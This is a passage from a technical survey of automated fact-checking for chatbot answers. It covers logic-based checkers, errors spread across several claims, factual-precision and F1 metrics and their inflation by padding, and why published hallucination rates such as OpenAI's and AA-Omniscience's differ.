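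The researchers relabelled several hundred examples by strict logic. They changed 71 from "entailment" to "neutral" and only 14 in the other direction. In one example, a clause limits the use of confidential information to the purpose for which it was disclosed, while the statement limits its use to the purposes stated in the agreement. The clause doesn't establish that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure, though most readers would treat the two limits as the same. The two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were over whether an example was "entailment" or "neutral".

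Five language models then translated the clauses and statements into logic. In one setting, the solver Z3 judged the formulas, and in another, the model judged them itself. The prompt in the second setting still asked for the result of running the solver, so a reader would think that a solver had confirmed the model's answer. The models often answered "entailment" or "contradiction" when Z3 returned "neutral". The reported rate of this error ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen's rate was 28.6% when invalid inputs were excluded.

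For all five models, the model's own verdicts nevertheless matched the strict labels more often than Z3's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, with 83.0% when it judged the formulas itself and 74.5% when Z3 judged them. Z3 applies a formula exactly as written, so it can't make up for a missing condition, whereas a model can try to infer the intended meaning. Broken code also lowered Z3's scores. After three repair attempts, 23.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs and 28.7% of Llama 3.1's were still unusable, though none of Claude's were.

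Prompting the models to write down the missing assumptions didn't solve the problem, because they also invented some. One clause required each party to return materials on request. The translation added permissions and obligations that survive the end of the contract, but the clause included neither. A missing assumption usually leads to a "neutral" label, but an invented one can produce a proof of something the evidence doesn't support.

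### Which verdict a fact-checker should want

A fact-checker shouldn't automatically adopt either the strict logical verdict or the common-sense one. Strict logic can be too cautious. A solver given only the fact that Marie Curie died in 1934 can't conclude that she was dead in 1940, because it also needs a rule that dead people stay dead. "Not enough evidence" would be an unhelpful verdict in that case. In a contract dispute, however, the unstated assumption may be what the parties disagree about.

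As future work, Wang and colleagues propose that when the solver returns "neutral", it should look for the smallest set of additional assumptions that would change the verdict. A lawyer would then decide whether to accept them. There are no results yet. In fact-checking, this would replace a bare "supported" or "not enough evidence" with a conditional verdict, such as "supported if the agreement states the purpose of disclosure".

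The claim that Marie Curie won the physics prize in 1911 is false. Evidence that she won it in 1903 would give the verdict "refuted if nobody can win the physics prize twice". A language model might make that assumption without stating it, but a reader who saw it could look it up and find it false. An assumption that could be false should be checked as a separate claim, while one as safe as "dead people stay dead" can go into a standing list of rules.

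### Translating back and forth

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, test a translation without a correct formula to compare it with. A language model translates a sentence into logic, the formula back into English, and that English into logic again. Each step is a separate call with no memory of the others. An SMT solver then checks whether the first and last formulas are equivalent by looking for a situation in which one is true and the other false. If they differ, a model identifies the step that first changed the meaning and tries to repair it, for up to three rounds.

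The researchers tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repair, the formulas matched for 45% to 67% of rules. Repair raised the share to about 85% for both sets when Claude did all the steps. When GPT-5.2 translated and repaired but Claude identified the faulty step, the share reached 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

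Passing the solver's check is only moderate evidence that a translation is faithful. A separate entailment model compared each original rule with its English back-translation. After repair, it classed the two as contradictory or unrelated 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed the check as for rules that passed. It still did so for about 16% of the rules that passed, although some of these classifications may be wrong.

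One of the researchers also judged 25 formulas without seeing the solver's verdict. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, but so were eight of the 11 that had failed. The remaining four of the 25 had only minor errors. In this small sample, most of the failures were false alarms, perhaps because the meaning changed in one of the later steps.

Round-trip checks miss an error in the first formula if the back-translation and the second formula repeat it. If the first formula for "Only children get free prescriptions" has its arrow reversed, an accurate back-translation will be "All children get free prescriptions". Translating that sentence into logic produces the same wrong formula, so the check passes. A person who knows no logic could still find the error by comparing the two English sentences.

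### Checking a formula against a grammar

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a language model's translation of a sentence into logic without using a second language model as the judge. The system analyses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of grammatical rules that linguists wrote by hand. This gives the sentence's possible readings, which fixed rules turn into formulas. For "Every student read a book", one formula allows each student to have read a different book, and another requires them all to have read the same one. Z3 then checks whether the language model's translation is equivalent to any of these formulas.

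If it is, FOL-Proof certifies the translation. It rejects a translation only after comparing that translation with every reading FOL-Proof can handle, and abstains if the search is incomplete or the solver can't decide.

FOL-Proof correctly classified all 2,000 pairs of sentences and formulas in one test, half of which contained a deliberate error. The best of the other methods scored 74.4%. FOL-Proof also agreed with the reference labels on 99.7% of 3,000 translations that language models had produced, only 23.1% of which were right. Clark and Katz also tried a version of the round-trip check, which accepted just 0.9% of the correct formulas among the 2,000 pairs. These comparisons used only small language models from 2024, so the results don't show how FOL-Proof compares with a current model acting as judge.

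FOL-Proof trades coverage for accuracy. On ProofWriter, a set of reasoning problems in simple English, it certified 77.8% of the reference formulas and abstained on the rest. When a reasoning program answered only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence in a problem, all the program's answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions. On two similar benchmarks, it answered 56.7% and 70.2%.

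A certified formula can also have a meaning no one intended. In five cases, FOL-Proof accepted a formula meaning "No A is B" for a sentence of the form "Some A is not B", because the grammar allows "not" to apply to the whole sentence. That reading would turn the true sentence "Some patients in England do not pay for prescriptions" into the false one "No patients in England pay for prescriptions".

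FOL-Proof also covers only a restricted form of English and needs a set of conventions for each new subject area. Long sentences can have thousands of grammatical analyses. FOL-Proof's logic has no equals sign or functions, so it can't express the ≠ conditions in "at least three" or the sum in Apple's accounts. For claims that count or calculate, a checker would need another safeguard, such as VeriFin's requirement that each formula come from a documented source.

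## Errors that lie between claims

A checker can extract every claim accurately, find good evidence and reach the right verdict each time, and still pass a misleading answer. The error may be in how the claims fit together, or in what the answer leaves out.

A language model can merge facts about two people with the same name into one biography. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked a Llama 2 model for a biography of Dick Hanley, and it described a man born in 1936 who died in 1970. Wikipedia has entries for two men with that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970, so each date is correct when checked separately even though no single Dick Hanley matches both.

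Events can appear in the wrong order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and Amy later goes out with John. An account that puts the outing first makes it look like the reason for the violence, even though all three events happened.

An answer can also join true claims with a false "because". Mars has less mass than Earth and rotates more slowly, but *LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that its lower mass isn't the reason for its slower rotation.

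Finally, an omission can reverse the impression a true statement gives. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example "Electronic gadgets mandatory for e-census in 2023". Readers may think they have to buy a device, but the government will provide the devices.

Checking a sentence whole, as earlier sections recommended for the one about Marie Curie, preserves the connections between its claims, but it doesn't help when claims in different sentences of a paragraph are misleading in combination.

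### Two people in one biography

To find out how often models merge people, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, shared on average by 4.6 people or other entities with their own pages. They gave each model the five passages that best matched a name and asked for a biography. The passages often covered more than one person, so the model had to choose one or tell them apart.

Their scoring method, D-FActScore, changes one step of FActScore. It first groups the facts that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person, then matches each group to a single Wikipedia page and checks all its facts against that page. The Hanley biography forms one group, so the swimmer's page can support the date of birth but not the date of death.

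Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways. The last two columns of the table give the average number of people a biography seemed to describe and the number whose facts it actually used.

| Model | Facts supported, any page | Facts supported, one page per person | People apparently described | People whose facts it used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
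| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on the ordinary metric but lower on the new one. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which makes each fact easy to support but does nothing to distinguish the people from one another.

These models are old, and current ones may mix up different people less often. But the scoring method has this weakness whatever the model, because a checker that accepts support from any page can't detect when a text merges two people. An automatic version of D-FActScore, using GPT-3.5, detected only part of the problem, lowering Llama's score by 8.9 points, while the human annotators lowered it by 16.4.

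Wikipedia also makes the task easier by giving each person a page. On the open web, a checker has to work out which pages are about the same person before it can restrict the evidence to them. An extractor can help by adding an identifying detail from the answer to the claim. For example, an ordinary verifier might catch the false claim "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970".

### True events in a false order

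Zheng and colleagues tested checkers on rearranged stories with a benchmark called MontageLie. It starts from 1,303 long texts, about half TV transcripts and half literary works, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events in chronological order, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini was then told that each event happened after the ones before it, and wrote a new account one event at a time.

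The benchmark measures the shuffling by the share of event pairs in the wrong order. The easiest false accounts reverse 80% to 90% of the pairs and the hardest only 5% to 15%, which is three to six of the 45 pairs in a ten-event account. People who inspected 200 of the accounts found that nearly all kept the original events but had a different meaning.

Each checker scored the true and false accounts against the source. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a checker scores a true account above a false one (50% for guessing).

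| Checker | Easiest | Hardest | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore does no better than guessing, as expected when the true and false accounts contain the same facts. Reading the whole text helps only a little. These models are all from 2024 or 2025. Within the Qwen3 family, the average rose from 50.9% for the smallest model to 63.5% for the largest one tested. Today's much stronger models would therefore probably do better, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

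DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It separates events from descriptions such as "Octopuses have three hearts", which have no place in a sequence. After checking each fact, it sorts the supported events twice, once in the order the source gives and once in the order the answer gives, and compares the two. The score is

α × S<sub>E</sub> × S<sub>EO</sub> + (1 − α) × S<sub>D</sub>

where α is the share of facts that are events, S<sub>E</sub> and S<sub>D</sub> are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and S<sub>EO</sub> is the share of event pairs in the right order. Take an answer with eight events and two descriptions, all supported, but with half of the event pairs reversed. FActScore would give it 1, while DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6.

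That is a large improvement on FActScore but only one point better than asking the same model to judge the whole text. The sorting is difficult, partly because a text can describe events out of order without misleading anyone, as in a flashback. The formula also treats all pairs alike, so swapping two unrelated scenes lowers the score as much as swapping Mike's violence with Amy's outing, although only the second swap changes who seems to be at fault.

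### False links between true claims

Chiang and Lee mention a kind of error that D-FActScore can't catch. Their example is a sentence to the effect that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Splitting it gives two true claims and drops the false causal link between them.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues ran three checkers on a small sample of 50 examples from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact whose truth depended on a logical link. SAFE missed 60% of the links, *VERISCORE*'s method missed 78%, and Factcheck-GPT missed 48%.

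They then built a larger dataset from 1,080 answers that GPT-4o wrote on 36 topics. Graduate students labelled 5,706 statements in these answers that link one claim to another. More than half of the links are causal. The others are conditional ("if"), temporal ("after") or concessive ("although"). About 78% of the statements are false, but this doesn't show how often chatbots make such errors, because GPT-4o was told to include them. Some of the false statements also contain a false claim, so an ordinary checker could catch those without examining the link.

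*LOREFACT* also describes a checker that judges the claims and the link separately. GPT-4o first checks whether a sentence contains one of the four kinds of link. If it does, the checker searches Google for evidence about the link, and five language models vote on whether the link holds. The sentence about Mars gets full marks for content and zero for logic. But the checker looks for links within single sentences, so the account of Amy and Mike could pass, because no sentence in it has to state that one event caused another.

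Evidence about a causal link is also harder to find than evidence about the facts it connects. Many sources give the height of Mount Fuji and the population of Tokyo, but probably none denies that one explains the other. A search can fail to either support or refute such a link, so "not enough evidence" will often be the best verdict.

### FactReasoner: judging claims together

Most checkers judge each claim separately, using only the passages found for it. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that puts all the claims and passages into one probability model, where each is a variable that can be true or false. Before the system looks at how they are related, it gives each claim a 0.5 probability of being true and each passage 0.99, on the assumption that the source is reliable. Passages from less reliable sources can start lower.

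A language model then compares the texts in pairs and decides whether one entails the other, contradicts it or is unrelated. Its confidence, p, sets the weight of the link:

| Passage | Claim | Weight if the passage entails the claim | Weight if the passage contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | p | 1 − p |
| True | False | 1 − p | p |
| False | True | p | p |
| False | False | p | p |

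The weights in the last two rows are the same whether the claim is true or false, because a false passage is not evidence for or against the claim.

In an example from Marinescu and colleagues, one passage entails a claim with p = 0.8 and another contradicts it with p = 0.9. The system finds the claim's probability by adding up the weights for each way the passages could be true or false.

- If the claim is true, the first passage contributes 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the second contributes 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108.
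- If the claim is false, the first contributes 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.206, and the second contributes 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9.

The two starting probabilities of 0.5 cancel out, which leaves

P(claim is true) = (0.8 × 0.108) / (0.8 × 0.108 + 0.206 × 0.9) = 0.32

The claim is probably false. Suppose the system then finds a third passage that contradicts the second but has no bearing on the claim. The second passage becomes less credible, and in the paper's example the claim's probability rises to 0.59. The size of the rise depends on the new contradiction's strength. With p = 0.9, the same arithmetic gives only 0.41, because the second passage started with a probability of 0.99.

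The researchers tested FactReasoner on 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and evidence from Wikipedia. Its F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.73 for FActScore's prompt, and its estimates of factual precision were off by an average of 0.11, compared with 0.16.

The gain came from sharing evidence between claims, as when a passage found for one claim settles another. A version of the system that linked each claim only to its own passages scored 0.71, no better than FActScore. Linking every claim to every passage raised the score to 0.83, and adding links between passages made no further difference. Resolving conflicts between passages, the point of the worked example, hardly mattered on this dataset, where most of the linked passages agreed.

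With Google results as evidence, the advantage nearly disappeared. FactReasoner scored 0.83 and FActScore 0.82, and FactReasoner's estimates of factual precision were slightly worse. Sharing evidence also requires many comparisons. A biography with 31 claims and three passages for each could need nearly 2,900, not counting any between passages.

FactReasoner does not link claims directly, so they can affect each other only through the passages they share. It would therefore give high probabilities to both facts about Mars without assessing the "because", unless the extractor made the causal link a separate claim.

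### What readers infer

Even a perfect translation into logic and a valid proof don't guarantee that a claim is safe to publish. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people regularly draw conclusions that a sentence doesn't logically imply. Their simplest example is "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." In logic, "and" means only that both things happened. Most readers will assume that the fight came first and probably that it led to the break-up. If John decided before the fight, the sentence is literally true but misleading.

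Several of their other examples start from a single established fact, that tariffs for France will go up 10%. Each sentence in the table follows from it by standard logic.

| Sentence that follows logically | What readers are likely to infer |
|---|---|
| Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%. | Other countries' tariffs might go up. |
| If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%. | If rates do decrease, the tariffs won't go up. |
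| It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%. | They might not go up. |

The second sentence follows because standard logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever B is true, even if A is unrelated to B. A solver would approve all three sentences, although the established fact supports none of the inferences in the right-hand column and contradicts the last two.

Chan and colleagues propose "claim expansion" as a remedy. A language model lists the conclusions that readers would probably draw from a claim. The checker then tests each conclusion, and the claim's score falls as the share it can't verify grows. The method relies on language models reasoning somewhat as people do, which researchers usually treat as a fault. Chan and colleagues therefore oppose training these models to follow formal logic strictly.

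Chan and colleagues don't test the proposal. The score depends on which conclusions the model lists, so several harmless ones can hide the one that matters. The model may also list conclusions that no reader would draw. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and suggest giving less weight to conclusions to which the model assigns low confidence.

Kekatos and colleagues accept the argument as a real limit on formal methods, though they consider it less serious for arithmetic claims. They also apply it to decomposition, where splitting a sentence may preserve its truth but lose what it implied. One response is to label implied meaning separately, as the prompt in *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) does by dividing valid inferences into those a passage states explicitly and those it only implies. A checker with these labels could report that an answer implies something false without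 calling any of its sentences false.

### What an answer leaves out

*Beware of deception* defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. The criterion of intent is hard to apply to a language model, and an accidental omission does just as much harm to a reader who buys an unnecessary device for the census. The change in meaning is therefore the useful part of the definition for checking a model's answers.

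A checker that extracts claims only from the answer can't detect what the answer leaves out, so it needs a separate list of what the answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes a system that retrieves documents about the user's question, extracts the important facts from them and measures how many the answer covers.

Coverage scores don't measure whether an omission misleads readers, so the checker has to ask whether adding the missing fact would change what they conclude. A biography that leaves out a minor film is less complete but doesn't mislead anyone. A census notice that covers every rule except who supplies the devices could score well for coverage and still give the wrong impression.

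Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, try to do this with a system called TRACER, which re-examines the verdicts of an existing fact-checker. It matches the evidence to the claim, infers what the claim is meant to suggest, and estimates how much the hidden information affects that suggestion. In the census example, the claim suggests that people have to buy a device, and adding that the government provides the devices would remove that suggestion. Adding TRACER to existing systems raised their F1 score on claims labelled "half-true" by up to 16 points. It may work less well on a chatbot's answer, because it relies on the intent behind a claim and the answer may not be meant to promote any particular message.

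*The Warrant Gap* treats omission as a separate type of error, in which a passage read alone supports the claim but the surrounding context defeats it. Its repair method checks the evidence against the full claim, but this doesn't solve the problem because rereading the claim can't recover a decisive condition that the claim leaves out.

### Checking relations as well as facts

The simplest improvement is to extract relations as separate claims. The sentence about Mars then yields three claims, one about mass, one about rotation and one about the causal link. To verify the third, the verifier needs evidence that connects the other two. Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2026) describe a check of this kind, which takes two events and the relation between them from the claim and looks for the same relation between matching events in the evidence.

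To check the order of events, the checker can date each event or, where there are no dates, record which events the answer places before others. It can then focus on pairs where the order affects blame, cause or credit. To check identity, it can group claims by the person or event they describe and require all the evidence for a group to be about that person or event.

*The Warrant Gap* tests a related safeguard against support that combines documents about different events. After the model reaches a verdict, a separate entailment model compares the full claim with every three-sentence passage of the evidence, and a fixed rule can overturn the verdict if the entailment result disagrees with it. This raised accuracy in nine of twelve combinations of model and dataset, although only three of the gains were statistically significant. In ten combinations, it also raised the share of "supported"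 verdicts that had adequate evidence.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects that methods like DoveScore still treat an answer as a list of separate facts, with one added measure such as event order. A checker with measures for order, identity and cause could still miss a misleading omission.

This is a good reason to judge the whole answer as well as its parts. On MontageLie, GPT-4o-mini did 14 points better when it read the whole text than when it checked atomic facts, but its overall score didn't show which events were out of place. It would be more useful to have a model read the answer, write down the main conclusions a reader would draw, and check those against the evidence as extra claims. One conclusion from the Hanley biography would be that a single man lived from 1936 to 1970, and one from the account of Amy and Mike would be that her outing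 provoked his violence. Both are false, and both are specific enough for an ordinary verifier to check.

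## Turning verdicts into a score or a decision

Once a verifier has labelled every claim in an answer, a company comparing two models wants to turn the labels into a score, while a person about to publish the answer wants to use them to decide which sentences to change.

### One answer, four scores

Suppose a chatbot writes this invented answer:

"Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She moved to Paris in 1891, studied at the Sorbonne and married Pierre Curie in 1895. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. She had two daughters, died in 1934 and is buried in the Panthéon."

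A checker might split this into ten facts: two from the first sentence, three from the second, two from the third and three from the last. Nine are true, and the other gives the wrong date for the chemistry prize, which she won in 1911.

If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones, factual precision is

P = S / (S + N)

which is 90% here. Counting sentences instead gives 75%, because one sentence in four contains an error. If the whole answer has to be right, it scores zero.

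N includes every claim without support, whether the evidence refutes it or the search found nothing. If the search had missed her burial in the Panthéon, precision would fall to 80%. A checker that excluded unsettled claims would report eight out of nine, or 89%.

Precision also takes no account of how much an answer tells the reader. "Marie Curie was a scientist" scores 100%. SAFE, the search-based checker, therefore has a second measure that compares the number of supported claims with a target, K:

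R<sub>K</sub> = min(S / K, 1)

F1 at K = 2 × P × R<sub>K</sub> / (P + R<sub>K</sub>)

With K set at 18, the answer about Curie has half the supported facts needed for full recall, so R<sub>K</sub> is 0.5 and F1 is 0.64. The one-fact answer has an F1 of 0.11.

K is difficult to choose. The same answer scores 0.95 if K is 9 and 0.39 if K is 36. The choice can also change which of two answers scores higher. A longer biography with 18 true facts and six false ones has a precision of 75% and scores 0.86 whether K is 9 or 18. That is lower than the short answer's score at K = 9 but much higher at K = 18. Wei and colleagues, who designed SAFE, used 64, the median number of facts in the answers they tested, and 178, the maximum. *TriQua* gives the subjectivity of K as a reason to measure precision alone, although doing so favours short answers.

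### How an answer can earn a better score without being better

The next table shows what happens to the biography's scores after some changes that add nothing useful.

| Version of the answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1 at K = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.64 |
| Repeats five true facts in a closing summary | 14 of 15 | 93% | 0.85 |
| Adds ten obvious facts, such as "Warsaw is a city" | 19 of 20 | 95% | 0.97 |
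| Replaces "in 1910" with "in the early twentieth century" | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0.71 |

Wei and colleagues added F1 to stop models from saying too little. But padding and repetition raise F1 much more than they raise precision, because every extra true claim counts towards the target, at least until the answer reaches K claims.

Neither measure reflects the loss of specificity in the vague version, though that version does remove an error, and a reader who only wants a rough idea of Curie's life loses little.

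Filler and repetition can inflate a score even when the model wasn't trained to exploit the metric. Extractors produce filler themselves, such as the claim "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", and a system that repeats its main points at the end of an answer gets the same benefit.

### Selecting and weighting claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed that obvious or repetitive claims can inflate FActScore and similar measures, and proposed a filter that sits between extraction and verification. Core gives each claim a weight according to how surprising it would be to someone who knew only generic things about the subject. In simplified form, the weight is

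w(c) = −log P(c | generic facts)

A reader who knows only that Curie was a person would be almost certain that she was born somewhere, so that claim has a weight close to zero. If the same reader thought there was, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance that she was born in Warsaw, that claim would have a weight of 6.9, using natural logarithms.

Core then looks for the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim entails another. This should remove "Warsaw is a city" and similar claims from the padded biography, and the summary from the repetitive one. Both biographies would then score nine out of ten again.

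Core should also help with FActScore's nine overlapping claims about John Nash's degrees, where one false detail made five claims false. Keeping only the most detailed version makes the error count about once. But that version passes or fails as a whole, so if only the year is wrong, the answer gets no credit for the degree or the university. Core also doesn't help when a date was vague from the start, because the answer contains no more precise version to keep.

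Even distinct, informative claims don't matter equally. A checker can allow for this by giving each claim an importance weight and computing

weighted precision = (total weight of supported claims) / (total weight of all claims)

If an answer about a medicine contains nine correct background facts, weighted 1 each, and a wrong dose, weighted 10, its ordinary precision is 90% and its weighted precision is 47%. The weighted score better reflects what a patient needs to know. But someone has to choose the weights, and the right choice depends on the reader. The year a drug was approved is trivial to a patient but may be decisive for a patent lawyer. It seems sensible to publish the unweighted score as well, so that readers can see how much the weights change the result.

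### Counting a triple and its qualifiers separately

*TriQua* introduces TriQuaScore, which gives partial credit by counting a claim's base triple as one unit and each qualifier as another. A claim with m qualifiers therefore has m + 1 units, and the score is the number of supported units divided by the total.

The claim about France's population has three units: the figure of 64.5 million, the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, the claim scores two thirds instead of zero.

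TriQuaScore also counts repeated units once. The extractor may turn a sentence about Ronaldo winning two trophies while he played for Corinthians into a triple for each trophy, with (played for, Corinthians) attached to both. That makes four units, of which three are distinct. If the club were wrong and both trophies were right, the score would be 67%, compared with 50% if the repeated unit were counted twice.

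The researchers compared the scores with human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies, using five language models in turn to extract and verify the claims. On average, TriQuaScore differed from the human score by 7.9 to 8.5 points, depending on the model. Treating each triple and its qualifiers as one claim increased the gap to between 9.2 and 10.1 points. Leaving duplicates in increased it less, to between 8.2 and 8.8 points.

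These gains are modest, and the comparison is biased towards small units. The human score is the share of supported atomic facts, so a method that counts small pieces should come closer to it than one that counts large claims, whether or not small pieces are the right thing to count.

Partial credit can also be too generous. Suppose an answer gives France's population as 90 million but gets the year and the exclusion right. The verifier marks only the base triple wrong, so the claim still scores two thirds, even though the date of a false figure is useless. Merging has a similar problem, because the same qualifier can be right on one triple and wrong on another. The year 1911 is correct for Curie's chemistry prize but wrong for her physics prize, so a program that treated it as a single unit would misreport one of them.

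### Error rates per claim and per response

Companies that publish error rates for their chatbots usually reverse the score and report the share that is wrong. In 2025, OpenAI measured its GPT-5 models and two older ones on ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing turned on. The first two columns of figures below come from OpenAI's chart. The claims per response are calculated from the number of correct claims OpenAI reports, and the last column assumes that every claim has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others.

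| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Claims per response | Responses with any error, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.5 | 29% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 6.5 | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 8.8 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 7.8 | 66% |

For gpt-5-thinking, the calculation is 1 − 0.955<sup>7.5</sup>, or about 29%. The reported 4.8% is about a sixth of that, and there are two possible reasons for the difference.

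One difference is that the 4.8% counts only responses with at least one *major* incorrect claim, while the 4.5% of claims that were wrong includes minor mistakes. If errors were independent, a major-error rate of only about 0.65% per claim would produce the 4.8%, which would mean that roughly one wrong claim in seven was major.

The other reason is that errors tend to cluster. A model that misidentifies a person will get several facts about them wrong, and questions on obscure subjects lead to more mistakes than questions on famous ones. At 7.5 claims per response, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.34 errors per response on average. If no response had more than one error, about 34% of responses would contain an error. If the errors all fell in responses where every claim was wrong, only about 4.5% would. The actual share is somewhere between, and it can't be calculated from the published averages.

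The 4.5% and the 4.8% therefore measure different things, even though they are close. For o3, the two corresponding figures are far apart. The choice of unit also affects how large an improvement looks. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the rate of incorrect claims fell by 65% and the rate of responses with a major error fell by 78%.

OpenAI has since changed its tests. *GPT-5.6* (2026), published with an August update to ChatGPT's models, reports the share of claims with a factual error, whether major or minor, and the share of responses with at least one. It uses three sets of deliberately difficult prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an error, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access grades the responses. The larger new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had factual error rates roughly 60%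 lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller one, GPT-5.6 Luna, had rates more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

A relative fall in the error rate doesn't measure how many errors remain, and its size depends on the unit. Suppose each response contains ten claims and errors are independent. Cutting the claim error rate by 60%, from 10% to 4%, reduces the share of responses with at least one error from 65% to 34%, a fall of 49%.

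OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses only conversations that users had flagged. It measures whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, with the largest gains at the lowest reasoning settings. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also tests for hallucinations on flagged cases.

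Whether a model repeats a known error is easy to judge, because there is a specific mistake to look for. But flagged conversations overrepresent errors that users can recognise, so a wrong date that nobody noticed is left out of the test. The selection can also make a newer model look better than it is, because the set contains mistakes that earlier models made and may include few that only the new one makes. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts should be much higher than in ordinary use, so they can't be compared with the GPT-5 figures from 2025.

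### Why published hallucination rates differ so much

Even in 2025, the choice of prompts made a large difference. OpenAI also tested five models, including o3 and gpt-5-thinking, on public prompt sets from LongFact and FActScore, again with browsing. Average hallucination rates ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%, so o3's rate was at most 5.7% on each of these sets, whereas it got 12.7% of its claims wrong on ChatGPT traffic.

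The *HalluHard* benchmark (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) starts from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and continues each one over several turns of conversation. Models have to cite a source for their factual statements, and the checker opens the source to see whether it supports what the model wrote. The hallucination rate covers all statements that lack proper support, including true statements with the wrong citation, so it is partly a measure of faithfulness. The best combination tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a rate of about 30%.

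*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, asks 6,000 short factual questions without giving the model a search tool. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. It doesn't measure how often its answers are wrong, as three invented models show:

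| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 0 | 5% | 100% |
| B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 75% |
| C | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20% | 25% |

Model A is by far the most reliable, but it has the worst possible hallucination rate, 100%, because it never declines to answer. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and counts declining as zero. On that index, A scores 90, B 30 and C zero. A hallucination rate quoted by itself should come with an explanation of its denominator, since most readers will take "100%" to mean that every answer was false.

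The published measures divide up as follows.

| Test | What counts as an error | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5, by claim | An incorrect claim | All claims |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, by response | A response with a major incorrect claim | All responses |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | A response with any error | Responses to conversations that users had flagged |
| *HalluHard* | A statement that its cited source doesn't support | Statements checked |
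| *AA-Omniscience* | A wrong short answer | Questions not answered correctly |

The method of averaging can also change the score. Suppose one response has two claims, one of them wrong, and another has 18 claims, all correct. Pooling all 20 claims gives an error rate of 5%, while averaging the two responses' error rates (50% and 0%) gives 25%.

Then there are the grader's mistakes. If the true precision is p, and the verifier wrongly rejects a share a of true claims and wrongly accepts a share b of false ones, the measured precision is

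p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

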